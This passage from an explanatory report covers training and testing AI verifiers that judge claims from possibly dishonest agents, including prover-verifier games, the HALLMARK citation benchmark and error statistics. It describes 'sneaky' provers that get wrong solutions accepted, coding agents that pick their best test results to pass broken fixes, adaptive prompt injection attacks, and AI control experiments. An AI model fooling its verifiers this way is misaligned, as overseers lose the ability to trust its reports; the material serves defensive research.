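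The 9-billion-parameter model first learned from example investigations. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one, with deductions for repeated requests and for taking more than six turns.

| Model | Closed cases it should close | Left open cases it should leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 18.7% |
| After examples | 44.9% | 93.5% |
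| After examples and reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no special training | 100% | 58.5% |
| Fixed guess for each source of cases | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The examples alone made the model too reluctant to close cases, and reinforcement learning corrected that. When Bi and colleagues also rewarded the quality of the written conclusion, as rated by another model, training collapsed and the model never closed a case.

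The last row shows another danger, which is that a model can score well by using a case's source instead of its evidence. Aviation and vehicle-defect investigations mostly ended without a cause, while those by the transport and chemical safety boards mostly found one, so a rule that used only the source did as well as the trained model. Bi and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy within each source, where such a rule scores 50%. The model's score rose from 48.2% to 74.1%, so it had learned more than the shortcut. They also tested the model after removing the evidence that a conclusion rested on. Once it had learned from the examples, the model closed 26 percentage points fewer cases than when they removed the same number of other items. Before training, the difference was 6 points. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but weakened this effect somewhat.

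A coding verifier could learn the same shortcut if one agent's fixes usually work and another's usually don't. It would then judge the agent instead of the evidence, and would keep accepting the first agent's work even after that agent got worse. To prevent this, the training set should contain enough true and false claims from every agent. Bi and colleagues did something similar by drawing examples equally often from each combination of source and correct decision.

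### Training against a source that misleads

Unlike case files, an untrusted source may try to fool the verifier. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 as a way to train a verifier for this. A prover earns a reward for persuading the verifier, whether or not the prover's claim is true, and the verifier earns a reward for judging correctly. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers learned to write wrong solutions that it accepted. The researchers trained the verifier and the provers in alternation, which made the verifier harder to fool. But the helpful provers solved fewer problems than a model trained only to answer correctly, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

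*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training separate "translators" to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. In each round, the translators learn from the verifier's scores, and a new copy of the verifier learns to predict which solutions are right. The verifier is trained with a logarithmic score, so it does best on average by reporting its actual estimate of the probability that a solution is right.

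This kind of training could teach a verifier to account for how evidence was selected without an explicit rule. In the earlier example, a verifier trained on enough reports of three passing tests would learn to state 0.51 if the agent always shows its best three of ten, and 0.85 if a test system picks them at random. But it learns how the sources in its training behave, so a new agent that selects differently could mislead it. In the prover-verifier games so far, the verifier saw whole solutions and could not request anything.

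In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist misleading evidence when choosing for a user, for example between financial products. Each case mixed reliable evidence with manipulative material such as invented endorsements or false urgency. The right choice was the one the reliable evidence supported. A right choice earned between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well the cited evidence supported the agent's reasons, and a wrong one earned between −1 and −0.5.

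| Model | Right choices before training | With a prompt about loyalty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% |

Training helped all three models, but a prompt helped the smallest one more. Claude Opus 4.8 made the right choice 87.9% of the time without the training or the prompt. After training, the share of well-supported reasons rose to more than 90%, partly because the models gave fewer reasons.

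The manipulative texts in these tests were fixed and came from the same process as the training texts. Huang and colleagues did test their agents against an unfamiliar opponent, but only to see whether the agents revealed private information. The results therefore don't show how the agents would handle a source that learns which manipulations work.

Some models resist deception without special training. In the two tests from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentioned earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6.1% and 9.1% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended. But at the higher rate, if half the answers it judged were right, only 92% of those it accepted would be right, even if it accepted every right answer.

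### From answering questions to checking claims

Most of this research trained models to answer questions, and no study combined abstention, requests and a source that adapts:

| Work | What the model learned to do | Could request evidence | Faced a misleading source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Answer or abstain | No | No |
| He and colleagues | Answer or abstain, to a stated target | No | No |
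| Liang, Zhai and Kang | Answer, or say what is missing | No | No |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Answer or abstain; in other runs, check programs | No | No |
| Garg and colleagues | Rate another model's solutions | No | No |
| Bi and colleagues | Decide whether a case file establishes a cause | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Choose on a user's behalf | No | Yes, fixed texts |
| Prover-verifier games | Judge solutions | No | Yes, one that learns |

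The threshold formulas apply to both answering questions and verifying claims, but the learned behavior may not transfer. A model trained to answer questions estimates its own ability, and it may learn to abstain when a problem looks hard. Verifying requires estimating whether someone else's claim is true, and that estimate also depends on what the source left out. A model that had learned to abstain only on difficult material might accept three passing tests because they are easy to read.

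The evidence on transfer is mixed. Abstain-R1 abstained more often on two sets of unanswerable questions that it had not seen in training. But on the investigations that Bi and colleagues collected, it correctly left open only 47.2% of the unresolved cases, while the model it was built from left open 68.3%. Poor formatting may explain some of this drop, because an answer without a clear decision counted as wrong. Huang and colleagues found that extensive training in mathematics made Qwen3-4B much worse at choosing correctly when part of the evidence was manipulative. Checking skills may transfer better between sources of similar work. Garg and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, and it was also useful for choosing among solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model.

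It is safest to assume that the coding verifier has to practice the real task. The developer could collect fixes from several agents, run every test to find out which fixes work, and let the agents choose which results to report. The developer should reward some of those agents for getting broken fixes accepted, and keep training them as the verifier improves. The training set should also keep reports from earlier versions of the agents, so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch old tricks while it learns to catch new ones.

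## Testing a verifier before relying on it

A verifier should be tested on claims that were not in its training data. Pairs of nearly identical reports can show whether its responses depend on the evidence. A larger set of claims with known answers can show how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors cause.

To build pairs for the coding verifier, the developer collects fixes and works out which of them really work. The developer then writes two reports about the same fix that differ in only one respect. The expected responses below follow from the probabilities and thresholds in the earlier examples:

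| What varies | First version | Second version | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | Three passes from tests picked at random | Passes on all ten tests | Yes, from abstain or request to accept |
| Repetition | Three passes | The same three passes, pasted three times | No |
| Who chose the evidence | Six passes from tests picked at random | The same six passes, which the agent chose as its best six of ten | Yes, from accept to abstain or request |
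| The source's gain, when its word is the only evidence | The agent gains nothing from acceptance | The agent earns a reward for acceptance | The stated probability should fall |
| The source's gain, when the verifier has run all ten tests itself | The agent gains nothing | The agent earns a reward | No |
| Reply to a request for the decisive test | The agent supplies a pass that the verifier can confirm | The agent refuses | Yes, from accept to abstain or reject |
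| Way of not answering | The agent refuses | The agent twice sends results from other tests | No, neither justifies accepting |

The right response in each version is the one the evidence justifies, even if it turns out to be wrong about the fix. For example, a broken fix can pass all ten tests. A verifier that accepts it on that evidence has responded correctly to the pair, although the developer still counts the result as a false acceptance in the totals.

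Some differences between paired versions are too small to change the verifier's response. For example, three passing tests do not justify accepting the fix, whether someone picked the tests at random or the agent chose its best three of ten. The developer should therefore record the verifier's stated probability as well as its response, or choose pairs whose versions fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold. Running each version several times shows how often the response changes by chance.

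### Why the test needs both kinds of pair

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, then tested how the judges responded to edits. Some edits kept the meaning the same, for example by reordering clauses. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The study measured both because a verifier that always abstained would be right on every pair where the meaning stayed the same, and one that reacted to any edit would be right on every pair where it changed.

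The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, so they would have scored well on a test with only those edits. But they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They most often missed stronger wording. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% for extending the claim to a new domain.

Three people decided which edits changed a claim, because a model might miss the same things the judges miss. They also found mistakes in the test. An early batch of padding that was meant to be harmless included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new assertion, and most of the annotators judged that about two thirds of those edits changed the claim. For the coding verifier, a program can often calculate the right response, but a person should still check the pairs for accidental differences.

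*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found similar insensitivity with medical conversations. When researchers rewrote a response so that it should get the opposite verdict, the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the rewrites or grading criteria may have been unclear, so the judge may not have been at fault in every failure.

A verifier can give repeated evidence too much weight. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested AI judges on 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges could not rely on prior knowledge. Two small judges accepted far more of these claims when they saw three reports instead of one, and they ignored a note that all the reports came from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account.

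Adding evidence also makes a report longer, which may itself change the verdict. Testing a third version, with irrelevant material of the same length as the evidence, separates the two effects. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the real one raised a judge's false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On another dataset, providing the correct source text raised three judges' accuracy, averaged across faulty and faultless statements, from 57–59% to 78–80%. The weakest judge with the text did better than the best one without it, although their prices differed at least tenfold.

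The verifier's explanation of its verdict cannot replace these pairs. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favored responses labeled as new or written by an expert, but cited clarity or completeness as their reasons. None of these studies varied how a source replied to a request, so a developer has to write pairs that test this from scratch.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a developer needs to know from the larger set of claims:

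- **False acceptance at fixed coverage** is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts when it gives a verdict on a set share of cases, such as 85%. Without a fixed coverage, a verifier could lower this rate just by abstaining more.
- **False rejection of honest sources** is the share of their true claims that the verifier rejects. Honest sources with little evidence to show need a separate figure, because a suspicious verifier is most likely to reject them.
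- **Total cost** adds up the losses from errors, abstentions and requests.
- **Useful requests** are the share of requests that could have changed the verdict. To find it, the developer replays each case with every possible answer, including any further requests that would follow, since several weak results can matter together.

Suppose two verifiers each judge 1,000 fixes, of which 800 work and 200 are broken. The losses are the usual 20 for accepting a broken fix, 4 for rejecting a working one and 1 for abstaining, and each request adds 0.10:

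| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Working fixes accepted / rejected / abstained on | 760 / 40 / 0 | 700 / 10 / 90 |
| Broken fixes accepted / rejected / abstained on | 30 / 170 / 0 | 4 / 136 / 60 |
| Requests | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy, counting abstentions as wrong | 93.0% | 83.6% |
| Total cost | 760 | 310 |

Verifier A is more accurate, but using it costs more than twice as much. To compare their false acceptances fairly, the developer should also have A abstain on its 150 least confident cases, so that both verifiers decide 85% of cases.

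### How accuracy rewards guessing

The same reversal happens with real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The first model is more accurate, but if each right answer earns one point, it scores lower than the second whenever the penalty per error is above about 0.04 points.

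Accuracy scores can also make an improvement look like a decline. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. Abstaining reduced every model's errors, but it also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell.

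They recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt and testing the model under several rules. A developer could give the coding verifier the same reports with different stated losses. For example, lowering the loss for accepting a broken fix from 20 to 2 should lower the verifier's acceptance threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. If the verifier accepts the same fixes in both cases, it is ignoring the losses, and a program should apply the thresholds instead.

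### The share of true claims

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and rejects the rest. It is right 95% of the time whatever the mix of claims, but the meaning of its verdicts depends heavily on that mix. These are the results for 1,000 claims:

| | 90% of claims are true | 10% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 855 | 95 |
| False claims accepted | 5 | 45 |
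| True claims rejected | 45 | 5 |
| False claims rejected | 95 | 855 |
| Acceptances that are wrong | 0.6% | 32% |
| Rejections that are wrong | 32% | 0.6% |
| Total cost | 280 | 920 |

When only 10% of claims are true, almost a third of the claims the verifier accepts are false. Rejecting every claim would then produce a loss of 400, less than half the loss from using the verifier. For only 5% of accepted claims to be false, the verifier would have to accept at most about 0.6% of false claims instead of 5%.

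Test sets often contain a far higher share of false claims than the verifier will see in use, because developers need enough of them to measure errors. The developer should therefore measure separately how often the verifier accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones, then use both rates to recalculate the results for the mix of claims expected in use. If that mix is uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation for a range of mixes.

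### What zero errors can show

If a verifier accepts none of n independent false claims, its true rate of accepting false claims is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. This is a shortcut for the earlier calculation, in which 59 verdicts without an error show that the error rate is below 5%. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

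Exact calculations give slightly lower limits. The first two rows come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) and the others from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026):

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only false claims count toward n. A set of 1,000 claims that is 90% true has 100 false ones, so even if the verifier accepts none of them, its false acceptance rate could still be about 3%. In the example where 10% of claims are true, the verifier would have to be tested on about 540 false claims, and accept none, to show that the rate is below 0.6%.

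The trials also have to be independent. A hundred runs on one broken fix show only how the verifier handles that fix, and ten rewordings of a report still test one claim. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in AI developers' published evaluations and found that their counts were not comparable. OpenAI's count came from repeated runs of one task, while Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A developer that reports 0% should also state how many cases it tested, how it chose them, and what it counted as an error.

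### HALLMARK, a test of citation verifiers

After the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero found made-up references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. Conferences now screen submissions automatically, and one, ICLR, reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing tools that could do this screening.

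HALLMARK has 2,526 references, 1,036 of them correct and 1,490 faulty. The faulty ones cover 14 types of error, including identifiers that lead nowhere and real papers with slightly altered titles. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by changing real ones and collected others from published papers. Each reference also has labels for six separate checks, such as whether the title exists and whether the authors match, so a developer can see which checks a verifier got wrong.

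In this table, "rejected" means that the tool flagged a reference as faulty. The rates come from the 1,119 references in the main public set. The fourth column gives the share of flags that would be right if 2% of references were faulty, which is a rough estimate for conference papers:

| Verifier | Correct references rejected | Faulty references accepted | Flags that are right at 2% faulty | Estimated price per 1,000 |
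|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 52.4% | 16% | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 9.4% | 11% | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 8.4% | 10% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 16.3% | 4% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 47.8% | 3.3% | 4% | $5.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 8.9% | 3% | $0.25 |
| bibtex-updater | 5.1% | 18.0% | 25% | about $0 |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 35% | not given |

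The price of running the model is a small part of the total cost. Among 1,000 references of which 20 are faulty, GPT-5.1 would flag about 420 and Opus 4.7 about 169. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, that is 14 hours of work for GPT-5.1 and less than 6 for Opus. GPT-5.1 is $3.45 cheaper to run but creates about 8 more hours of work.

The choice between Gemini and Opus depends on how bad a missed faulty reference is compared with a false alarm, and on the share of references that are faulty. If 2% are faulty, Opus would catch about 9 more faulty references per 1,000 references checked than Gemini, and wrongly flag about 102 more correct ones. Opus is then the better choice if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% were faulty, Opus would be better if a miss was at least about as bad as a false alarm.

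Kim and colleagues recommend a tool with few false alarms for a conference that has little reviewing time and few faulty references. A tool that catches more makes sense when faulty references are common, a miss would do serious harm, or people can handle the extra flags. A person should check every flag, because when only 2% of references are faulty, most flags from every verifier in the table would be false alarms.

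Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. It was treating missing evidence as a refutation, even though no database covers every paper. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect with a simple program that searched three databases. When the program flagged every reference missing from at least one database, it flagged 72.9% of the correct references. When it flagged only those missing from all three, it flagged 4.9% of the correct references but caught just 25.1% of the faulty ones, because an altered reference can still have a real title.

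Kim and colleagues' own tool, bibtex-updater, combines the stricter rule with a search for contradictions, such as the wrong authors. In the last row of the table, it decided 882 of the 1,119 references itself and sent the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. They developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so it would probably do worse on new kinds of error.

The way a test counts abstentions can greatly change the measured error rate. The table counts each of bibtex-updater's abstentions as an acceptance, which gives a false acceptance rate of 18.0%. Among the 86% of references it decided, it accepted only 0.8% of the faulty ones. If its abstentions go to a person, 0.8% is the false acceptance rate for the cases it decides, and the developer also has to account for the work of reviewing the other 14%. When the models abstained on the tenth of cases where they were least confident, Opus's false rejection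 rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence scores were much less informative, and its rate barely changed.

A developer should test a verifier with the exact prompt and model version that will be in use, and repeat the test regularly, because a good result may not last. GPT-5.1 rejected 75.9% of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. On the same set of references, Opus 4.7's false rejection rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, apparently because the service behind the model had changed. Changing the prompt moved a model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of models stayed much the same.

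As with conflicting evidence, the labels used to test a verifier can be doubtful. For example, a different verifier ranks first if citing a real paper under the wrong conference doesn't count as a hallucination.

HALLMARK doesn't test whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. For that task, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy was nearly perfect when the verifier could read the paper and 66% to 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. A test should therefore give the verifier only the access it will have in use. Badalova and Mayr (2026) reviewed five citation checkers in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and found them useful as early warnings but limited by database coverage and inconsistent results.

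### Why a fixed test says little about an adaptive source

An average error rate depends on how often each kind of false claim appears in the test, but an adaptive source can choose the kind that the verifier accepts most often. Suppose a test contains 14 kinds of false claim in equal numbers, and the verifier accepts 2% of the claims of each of the first 13 kinds and 50% of the last kind. Its average false acceptance rate is 5.4%, but a source that discovers the weakness and uses only the last kind will succeed half the time.

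HALLMARK found that most models caught nearly all the easy errors but did much worse on swapped authors and slightly altered titles. A developer should report the verifier's score on its worst category next to the average. Even then, a source may invent a kind of false claim that the test doesn't include.

More test cases do not solve this problem, because the 3/n rule covers only new claims that resemble the tested ones. Tests of defenses against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent, show how much more often attacks can succeed when attackers adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average for one model, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8%.

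AI control experiments study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems may be working against their developers. In these experiments, a model plays the dishonest source, so the source can adapt to the verifier in ways a fixed test set can't. A low false acceptance rate on a fixed set is still worth requiring, since a verifier that fails there will also fail against a source that adapts. But the developer should treat passing that test as a minimum requirement and test again whenever the source has had a chance to learn from the verifier's decisions.
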